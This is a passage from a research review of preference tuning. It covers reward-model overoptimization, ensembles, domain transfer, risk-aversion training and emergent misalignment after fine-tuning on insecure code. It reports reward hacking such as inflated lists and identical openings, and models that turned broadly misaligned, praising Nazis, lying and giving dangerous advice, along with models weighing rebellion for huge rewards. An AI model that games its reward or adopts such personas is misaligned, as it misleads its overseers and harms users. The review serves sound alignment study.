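Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

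Win rates rose and then fell with all three methods as the KL divergence grew. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems more certain than the curve's exact shape.

When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then declined. This strengthens the case against hard DPO training, because the earlier worry, that DPO pushes score gaps toward infinity, mainly concerned repeated training. The small β may explain why quality can fall within one pass. With β at 0.01, a score gap of only 1 means changing the odds between two answers by a factor of e^100.

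Rafailov and colleagues also explain where the probability can go. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with answer C. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, the DPO loss is lowest when they stay equally likely. A policy that writes each half the time achieves this, but so can a policy that writes C almost every time. Real datasets leave many such gaps because they cover a tiny fraction of possible answers. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that weren't in the data.

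The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model overoptimized much less, and with IPO its quality hardly declined at all. This is compatible with the 2022 finding about policy size because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, based on their simplified model of preference tuning with independent, normally distributed quality. If K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that an answer suits a given prompt, then the average gain in quality, in standard deviations, is at most

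√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The K part limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance, even with perfect knowledge of quality. The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + t/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K).

The other part limits how much a developer can learn from the comparisons. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, so the most a developer could do in this model is pick the best of those. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so the limit grows extremely slowly with the number of comparisons.

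In the most favorable case, p = 1. With 3,000 comparisons, log(6,001) is 8.7, so the limit is √17.4, or about 4.2 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, log(600,001) is 13.3 and the limit is the 5.2 mentioned earlier, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than a quarter.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies for one pass on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts they sampled 8,192 answers, then found the value of n at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak across dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The fit was nearly as good when random noise reversed about a third of the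 labels.

These results rule out steady returns to more data, but they don't determine the formula. For the smallest proxy, a line in plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when labels were accurate. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

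Unlike the 2022 curves, the law gives a limit on the best result any policy could achieve with the data. This limit levels off but never falls, although optimizing against a particular proxy can still push a policy past its peak and make it worse. Aouad and colleagues chose n using the gold scores, which a developer working with real users wouldn't have.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

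Whether a better reward model helps depends on how one measures "better". *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that read two short stories and write a verdict on which is better. The judges had 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which the researchers had trained on Reddit votes. The researchers then used the smaller judges in online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

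Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, while others gave only a verdict. On stories by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained policies with a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Those policies also lost less after their peak, with an average drop of 60 Elo points by the end of training, compared with 130 for the reasoning judges. (On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.)

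More training could also make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of story pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300 steps, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

The advantage of verdict-only judges may not be real, because the gold judge was also a verdict-only model and may favor the same stories. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. More generally, a reward model's close fit on familiar answers seems to be a poor guide to how a policy will turn out. Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between how accurately a DPO-trained model ranked preference pairs and how good its summaries were.

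Larger judges helped, even when they were much larger than the policy. With verdict-only judges, larger policies reached higher ratings. But with reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, while smaller ones were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. So larger policies can decline sooner in some settings.

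Harder optimization didn't always give worse results. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002 with a verdict-only judge, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. In their incomplete records of KL divergence, these policies are less than 1 nat from their starting point, which is probably too close for a decline to show.

### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates may get an ordinary score from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) by repeating the 2022 experiment with open models. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty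 for disagreement from the average.

With best-of-n, quality didn't fall even at 12,500 samples when several reward models were combined by taking their lowest score or by penalizing disagreement between them. When their scores were simply averaged, quality fell if the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

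Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, after working with human preferences. They pretrained five models and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data, but their scores diverged more as a policy was optimized against one of them. The scores diverged most between models from different pretraining runs, so ensembles that mixed pretraining runs worked best. On a summarization task, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a typical single model.

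Even the best ensembles failed to prevent some reward hacks, because every member had the same bias. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

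Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this. If each of J models has errors with variance 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average score has an error variance of

1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. Disagreement between the models reflects only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces. Afrin and Shihab prove that shared errors can't be detected from the scores alone, so finding them requires an outside measure of quality.

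One study found that a panel of four models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The study also used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Averaging the five models' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single model did, and no more sophisticated way of combining the scores clearly beat averaging. A very weak model had written the answers, so the size of the benefit may be different for answers from stronger models.

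### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism, which means scoring an answer lower when its quality is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers all the rules for combining scores that Coste and colleagues tried:

cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−score / β))

If four reward models give an answer a score of 2 and a fifth gives it −2, the average is 1.2. The cautious score is 1.1 when β is 10 and −0.5 when β is 1, and it approaches the lowest score, −2, as β approaches zero. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the cautious score is the average minus a penalty for disagreement, which is the variance divided by 2β. But if all five models overrate the answer by the same amount, the formula does not correct the error.

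Measuring how unusual an answer is can help with errors that reward models share, since it doesn't depend on the models disagreeing. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical answers to grade-school math problems. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. They tested this with best-of-n on the same kind of problem, on harder math, and on a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

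| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| Harder math | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on familiar problems. But picking the most typical answer, without using the reward model, worked nearly as well on those problems and better on the other two tests. Much of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from relying less on a poor reward model. A developer who wants answers better than the model's typical ones would still need a reward model that can recognize them.

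The same idea could apply to DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF both treat the learned reward as exact, and proposes a pessimistic version of DPO.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and it requires nothing extra if the developer knows where quality peaks. The usual training statistics can't be used to find that point. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the DPO loss didn't track win rates either. The developer needs a separate judge, but one trained on the same preference data may share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues detected more reward hacking in their policies with a general-purpose language model that hadn't seen that data than with their usual evaluator. Regular ratings by people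 would be safer, though more expensive.

Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the KL limit in advance, at roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 12.6 nats if every answer suits every prompt, but only 5.7 if one in a thousand does. Developers don't know p, so the rule is more useful as a reminder to optimize less when they have less data. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to reinforcement learning, which reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

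A developer can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. In the earlier example, with b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise the score from 1.8 to 4.3. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. Each round would also have a d of only about 1.1, and the formula is least reliable when d is small. Still, new comparisons address the cause of the decline more directly than stopping does, because they train the reward model on the kinds of answers it has been scoring wrongly.

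### Familiar prompts and borrowed judges

In nearly all of these experiments, the test prompts came from the same kind of source as the training prompts, whether instructions, Reddit posts or story ideas. The curves show what happens as answers become unfamiliar while the kind of prompt stays the same. The math and reasoning tests are a partial exception, and in those the reward model's failures were worst on the varied reasoning tasks.

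The judge was usually another model, and a high score from such a judge can hide obvious faults. In one of the story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the answers from a policy at its peak gold rating had the same opening line. Human readers would probably have noticed the loss of variety much sooner.

None of the experiments gave the policy an opportunity to deceive someone, misuse a tool or resist being shut down. A policy past its peak writes worse summaries or stories by the gold model's standard, but it might still refuse a dangerous request as reliably as before. Even at its peak, a policy might behave badly when a new situation gives it a reason to.

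## Whether preference-tuned behavior carries over to new domains

Studies of transfer to new domains train a model on one kind of prompt and test it on another, which most of the overoptimization experiments don't do.

"Tight fitting" means two things in these studies. One is adding a preference stage after SFT, which puts more optimization pressure on the model. The other is adding examples from the new domain, which makes the training data resemble the test data.

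### RLHF against imitation

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT, best-of-n and RLHF on summarization and instruction following. The experiments used OPT and LLaMA as base models, and GPT-4 compared each tuned model's answers with reference answers. Some test prompts came from the same source as the training data and others from elsewhere.

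RLHF did better than SFT on the unfamiliar prompts, and its advantage grew as the prompts became less like the training data. If extra optimization always made behavior brittle, the advantage should have shrunk. But RLHF also learned from comparisons that SFT never used, so its advantage may have come from that extra information rather than from the extra optimization.

However, when Kirk and colleagues sampled repeated answers to the same prompt, the RLHF models' answers were much more alike than the SFT models'.

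### From Reddit posts to news

Karouzos and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, using SFT and five preference methods: DPO (explained in earlier sections), KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO combines imitation of the chosen answer with a penalty that lowers the odds of the rejected one. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO is a variant that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

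They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. For summaries and advice, a judge model, GPT-5-nano, chose between the model's answer and a human one, so a win rate of 50% means the two were about equally good. The table shows Llama's win rates on summaries. In the first three columns of figures, all the training data came from Reddit. In the last column, both training stages used synthetic data about news articles.

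| Method | Reddit posts | News | Gap | News, after synthetic news data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | – |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 83.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 | 83.0% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 | 82.4% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 61.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 80.2% |

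Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of answers, are "highly brittle under domain shift". But DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news, at 58.1% and 58.8%. The gap between Reddit and news scores, which seems to support the paper's conclusion, is about eight times as large for DPO as for GRPO because DPO did far better on Reddit posts.

Before any tuning, the base model's win rates on Reddit and news already differed by 29 points. SFT and DPO together raised its win rate by 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 points on news, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. Part of the gap may come from the human summaries, because a Reddit user's summary of their own post is probably easier to beat than a news outlet's.

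A developer would have little reason to want PPO's negative gap, even though it looks like excellent generalization. PPO did slightly better on news than any other method trained on Reddit data, but on Reddit it lost everything the model had gained from SFT.

The gap between Reddit and news scores is even more misleading for OLMo. After SFT and then DPO on Reddit data alone, the model scored 40.7% on Reddit and 41.7% on news, close to where it started. When the SFT data also included news, the same DPO training brought it to 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news. The gap grew from about −1 to 21 percentage points, even though the second model was much better in both domains.

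### Questions about cooking

The gaps were small when the researchers trained models on questions from an engineering forum and tested them on a cooking forum, but training had produced little improvement to carry over. Llama's base model won 54.6% of comparisons on engineering questions, and after training on engineering data the six methods won between 54.1% and 61.0%. On cooking questions, the base model won 61.4% and the trained models won between 58.1% and 62.0%.

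The judge's original scores also didn't reflect a change in style. One user asked why cooks put celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey. A model trained on engineering answers explained that the vegetables soak up fat, which could otherwise smoke or start a fire. A cook would probably have mentioned gravy or stock. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers that didn't sound like a cook's, the scores of models trained only on engineering data fell by 3 to 4 points.

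### From cybercrime to violence

In the safety experiment, the score is the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. These are some of the results for OLMo when both stages used only cybercrime data:

| Method | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| SFT, then KTO | 65.7% | 61.6% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 47.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.3% | 46.6% |

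KTO raised the model's safety score by 30 points on cybercrime and 13 on violence. ORPO made the model safer on cybercrime but less safe on violence. That decline is better evidence of brittleness than a smaller gain would be, because a developer who tested only on cybercrime would have thought the model had improved. GRPO had the smallest gap between the two domains, but its score on violence also fell slightly.

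KTO was less dependable on Llama. After SFT on cybercrime data, it scored 35.5% on violence, barely above the base model's 32.9%, but without SFT it scored 70.5%. A gap this large between two versions of one method makes it risky to judge methods by single scores. The moderation score also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would score very well.

### Data from the new domain

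Data about the new domain helped most. Karouzos and colleagues assumed that nobody had collected human preferences there, so they had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, write three answers to each prompt. They then paired each of these with the dataset's original answer, which they treated as the rejected answer.

Training on these pairs raised Llama's win rate on news by at least 20 points for every method except PPO (first table, last column). The choice among the other five methods then mattered much less, with win rates within 5 points of each other, compared with a spread of more than 23 points when they had only Reddit data. Training OLMo on synthetic pairs about violence raised its safety score on that topic to about 96% with KTO, ORPO and GRPO.

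Models trained on news articles can't test transfer to news, but they do test transfer in the opposite direction, from news to Reddit, because they had seen no Reddit posts. After SFT on synthetic news summaries, Llama won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit, more than any model in the table that had trained on Reddit data. OLMo likewise scored above 99% on cybercrime after training on synthetic pairs about violence. Training on good answers from one domain can apparently improve a model more in a second domain than training on weaker answers from that second domain.

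Some of this success may reflect the judge's preferences. In a sample of 200 synthetic pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's news summary to the human one 96.5% of the time. The win rates use the same judge and the same human summaries, so a model can score well by imitating the larger model's style.

Karouzos and colleagues also used answers in the teacher's style for the original domain, to separate the effect of style from that of subject. DPO on those pairs gave a 62.9% win rate on news, compared with 58.1% for the original Reddit data and 78.5% for synthetic news pairs. The teacher's style therefore explains about 5 points of the 20-point gap between the original Reddit and synthetic news data, and training on news explains the other 15 or so.

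In summarization, a small amount of relevant synthetic data helped about as much as ten times that amount. Cutting the data by 90% changed the win rate on news by less than 1.5 points for SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO.

The order of SFT also mattered. Surprisingly, the model did worse on news when it trained on news last, with a win rate of 35.2%, compared with 56.4% when it trained on Reddit posts last. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the later training on news eroded the general summarizing skill the model had learned from Reddit.

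### What the models lost in variety

The synthetic pairs also made the models repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles and measured how much the summaries of each article differed in meaning, where 0 means all alike. With only Reddit data, the SFT model scored 0.46 and the preference-tuned models scored between 0.21 and 0.41. This agrees with the 2023 finding that preference tuning reduces variety. With synthetic news data, the models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO all fell to 0.07 or 0.08.

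The summaries of different articles also became more alike. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began with "The article discusses" and continued in the same pattern. About 10% of the summaries followed this template, close to the teacher's rate of 10.5%. The rate was about 0.2% in summaries by people and by models trained on Reddit data. The judge saw one article at a time, so the repetition didn't affect the win rate.

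Low variety in a model's answers can be a kind of brittleness because it makes retrying less useful. Suppose two models each answer well 80% of the time on average. If the first model's attempts at each prompt succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of 16 attempts fail is about one in 150 billion, so a user who dislikes the first answer can ask again. If the second model gives nearly the same answer every time, about one prompt in five fails on all 16 attempts, and best-of-n sampling can't help.

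A model with few ways of answering may also lack the one a new situation calls for. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes models that, after preference tuning, wrote rhyming poems even when the user asked for unrhymed ones, presumably because rhyming did well in training.

Low variety can be an advantage when the repeated behavior is the right one. If a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding. Developers would like the model to refuse such requests with complete predictability, even though they want variety in how it helps.

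Developers may not have to give up variety for better scores in a new domain. With synthetic news data, GRPO's win rate was only 3 points below SFT's, but its summaries were more than three times as varied, at 0.25. GRPO may have picked up less of the teacher's phrasing because it scores answers that the model writes itself, while SFT trains the model to copy the teacher's text.

### Another ranking of the methods

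In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) tested PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. They trained on about 9,700 general instructions and 10,800 safety examples, then evaluated on other instruction sets, summaries of Reddit posts, and two new sets of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers, and humans agreed with it 81% of the time in a check of 1,920 answers.

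All the methods were about equally accurate on familiar instructions, but DPO and KTO were the most accurate on unfamiliar ones and SFT the least. This matches the 2023 result that imitation and preference tuning can differ mainly on new prompts. PPO and DPO did best on safety, while ORPO's safety fell sharply on the new harmful requests.

The poor result for ORPO agrees with what happened to OLMo on violence, but the result for PPO differs from the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, in which PPO hardly changed OLMo's safety. Even after SFT on both kinds of harmful request, the model scored 36.6% on cybercrime and 49.5% on violence, each within 1.4 points of the base model. PPO depends on a separate reward model and many settings, so its performance may reflect a particular implementation more than the method.

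Janiak and colleagues also changed the source of the reference answers that responses were judged against. For familiar harmful requests, the references came from an existing dataset. For new ones, Llama-3.1-70B wrote them and people then corrected them. Llama-3.1-70B was also the judge, so it may have rated those references too highly, which would make every method appear to generalize worse than it did.

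### What the theory guarantees

Several theorems give conditions under which preference tuning will "generalize", but the word usually means something narrower than carrying over to new domains. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, ask how often a model trained on partly wrong labels will correctly rank new pairs from the same source as its training data. Their analysis covers DPO, IPO and similar methods.

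They assume that each answer is a single token and that there are only two possible answers. The model's internal representations of the prompts lie on a sphere in two clusters, one for prompts where the first answer is better and one for prompts where the second is. Raters reverse each label with probability ε, independently of everything else. (A second version, where raters make more mistakes on close calls, gives similar results.) If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

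c × e^(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. For d = 4,096, the exponential is 0.02 when γ is 0.1, and about one in three million when γ is 0.2. Distinguishing the two kinds of prompt becomes very easy once the clusters are reasonably compact.

This holds as long as ε stays below one half by a margin proportional to

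((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million makes the margin about eight times smaller. With enough data, then, a model can learn the right ranking even if raters get nearly half the labels wrong, because independent mistakes cancel out. A preference for flattery that most raters share wouldn't cancel out, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

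The guarantee also applies only early in training, before the loss has fallen far from its initial value. Im and Li chose this limit because developers usually stop early to avoid overfitting. The theorem therefore supports light training on noisy labels, but it doesn't cover training that continues until the model fits the mistaken labels.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a generalization bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. They assume that the reward is a linear function of features of the answer, and that the training data cover those features well enough. The second assumption is likely to fail in a new domain. For example, if a model is trained on engineering answers that don't vary in how much they sound like a cook's, more of those answers won't teach it that sounding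 like a cook matters on a cooking forum.

### Caution about enormous gambles

Developers sometimes can't collect data from the domain that matters most. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) studies risk aversion as a proposed safeguard against AI systems with bad goals. A risk-averse system might prefer a modest but safe reward for cooperating with people to a small chance of a huge reward for rebelling. Developers can train a model on low-stakes gambles, but they can't test it by giving it a real chance to seize vast resources.

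For example, suppose a model must choose between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $120. The gamble is worth $60 on average, so a model that maximizes the average payoff will take it, while a sufficiently risk-averse one will take the $50. Taking the $50 fits both "avoid large risks at any scale" and "avoid large risks with everyday sums of money", so choices like this leave the same ambiguity as the earlier honesty examples.

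Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to be cautious at low stakes, then recorded how often it chose a safe option called "Cooperate" when the stakes were astronomically high, up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

| Training at low stakes | Chose "Cooperate" at very high stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| DPO | 52% |
| SFT | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |

Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. With all four methods, some caution carried over to the large gambles, and the effect also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. That is impressive transfer for such a large change in scale. But even with the best methods, the model still chose the risky option about 30% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues say is too often for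 a reliable failsafe.

SFT did better than DPO here, the reverse of what the studies of summaries and instructions found. One possible reason is that choosing between two options makes little use of the skills that preference tuning improves, such as writing clearer answers. The researchers also fine-tuned a reward model, which scored suitably cautious reasoning above reckless or overly timid reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Training a model to score good reasoning higher was apparently easier than training a policy to act on it consistently.

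These are still answers to questions about hypothetical gambles. An agent with a real opportunity to take control might not treat it as the same kind of choice.

### Nobody turned up the pressure

None of the main comparisons in these studies holds the data and method fixed and changes only how hard the model is trained. Karouzos and colleagues made one pass over the summary and advice data and four over the safety data, and kept β at 0.1 for DPO and KTO. When they used a tenth of the synthetic data, they also reduced the number of training steps. Going from SFT to RLHF adds preference data as well as optimization pressure.

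Differences in training strength may confound comparisons between methods. When training Llama, Karouzos and colleagues used a learning rate for DPO that was more than 12 times the rate for KTO. This could explain some of the difference between the two methods' results, although the learning rate scales the size of each update and doesn't directly measure optimization pressure.

A direct test would train one model on one preference dataset with several values of β, save copies during training, and score every copy in both the original domain and a new one. In the earlier DPO experiments, quality on familiar prompts sometimes peaked within a quarter of a pass through the data. If quality in the new domain peaked even sooner, a developer who stopped at the best score on familiar prompts would have trained too long for the new domain. If it peaked at the same point or later, tighter fitting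 would be no more harmful in the new domain than in the original one.

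## Whether narrow training turns into broad misbehavior when it runs too long

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have run a test much like the one just described. They save copies of a model during training, then score each copy on the trained task and on unrelated questions. But they train on bad examples, and mostly with SFT rather than preference tuning. "Tight fitting" here means continuing to train on a narrow task after the model has largely learned it. In the reinforcement learning experiments, it means optimizing the model for a reward that favors bad behavior.

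### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. Afterward, the model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

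How often this happens depends on the questions. The widely quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterward because these produced interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. When they repeated the experiment, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code. The two copies differed most, by 32 points on a 100-point alignment scale, when asked for their one wish. They differed by less than 3 points when a user mentioned being bored.

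In the original study, Betley and co-authors also trained a control model on secure code. It didn't become broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code must have mattered, and not just the fine-tuning. In another control, the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose. The answers still contained flaws, but they found no broad misalignment. This suggests that the model was learning from what the answers implied about the assistant. A model that infers a character from its training examples, as in the persona argument, would treat the two kinds of insecure code differently, because hiding a flaw from a user who trusts you is a kind of betrayal and supplying one for a class is not.

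In the educational control, the framing seems to have confined the broad misbehavior to certain contexts without removing it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational data wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. With the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", they also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4.1 when they added cues from the training prompts.

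### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad examples, then added each one to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misbehavior.

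One feature had a particularly strong effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the models trained on bad answers suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the persona argument. They propose that training on bad answers strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining.

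Misbehavior can spread even when the model isn't trained to copy bad text. The same team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving inaccurate answers about health, law and car maintenance, and for writing insecure code. A reward is a single number per answer, which carries much less information than a written demonstration, but the training still caused significant misalignment in many of these areas. Misalignment increased as training went on, although the models also became less coherent. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of some models.

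A related explanation is that broad misbehavior is simply easier to learn than narrow misbehavior. Soligo and co-authors (2026) compared the two by measuring how efficient and how stable each solution was, and the general one came out well ahead, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

As a simplified picture of why this might happen, suppose an adjustment of size 1 makes a model careless about harm on every prompt. To confine the carelessness to code, the model would need a second adjustment, perhaps of the same size and perpendicular to the first, that cancels the first on all other prompts. The total change would have size √2, or about 1.4. If the training data contain only code, the underspecification problem recurs, but the broader rule has an advantage because it requires a smaller change.

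Even so, the misbehavior doesn't spread evenly. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) made twelve sets of bad examples by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. For example, training on bad medical advice would be more likely to lead to bad financial advice than to bad medical summaries. Some tasks also leave less room for misbehavior, since it's hard to write a harmful summary of a math passage that still makes sense.

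The same researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial data, where they could control how well it knew each task. When they then trained it to give "bad" answers on one task, the misbehavior spread further across subjects when the model had originally learned that task well. This comparison covers only six tasks, and "bad" was a label for one of two equally sensible outputs.

### Stopping once the model has learned the task

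Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether broad misalignment comes from learning the bad task or from continuing to train afterward. They used 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated most runs with a second random seed.

To measure misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code finished this one with "end the friendship". The copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. Another model scored each completion, and they counted a run as affected if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one.

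Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were affected with both seeds. Three others were affected with one seed, making seven affected runs. For each of these runs, the researchers looked for the latest saved copy that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. Training lasted about 40 steps.

| Affected run | Last step without a significant difference | Share of the insecure-code task learned by then |
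|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

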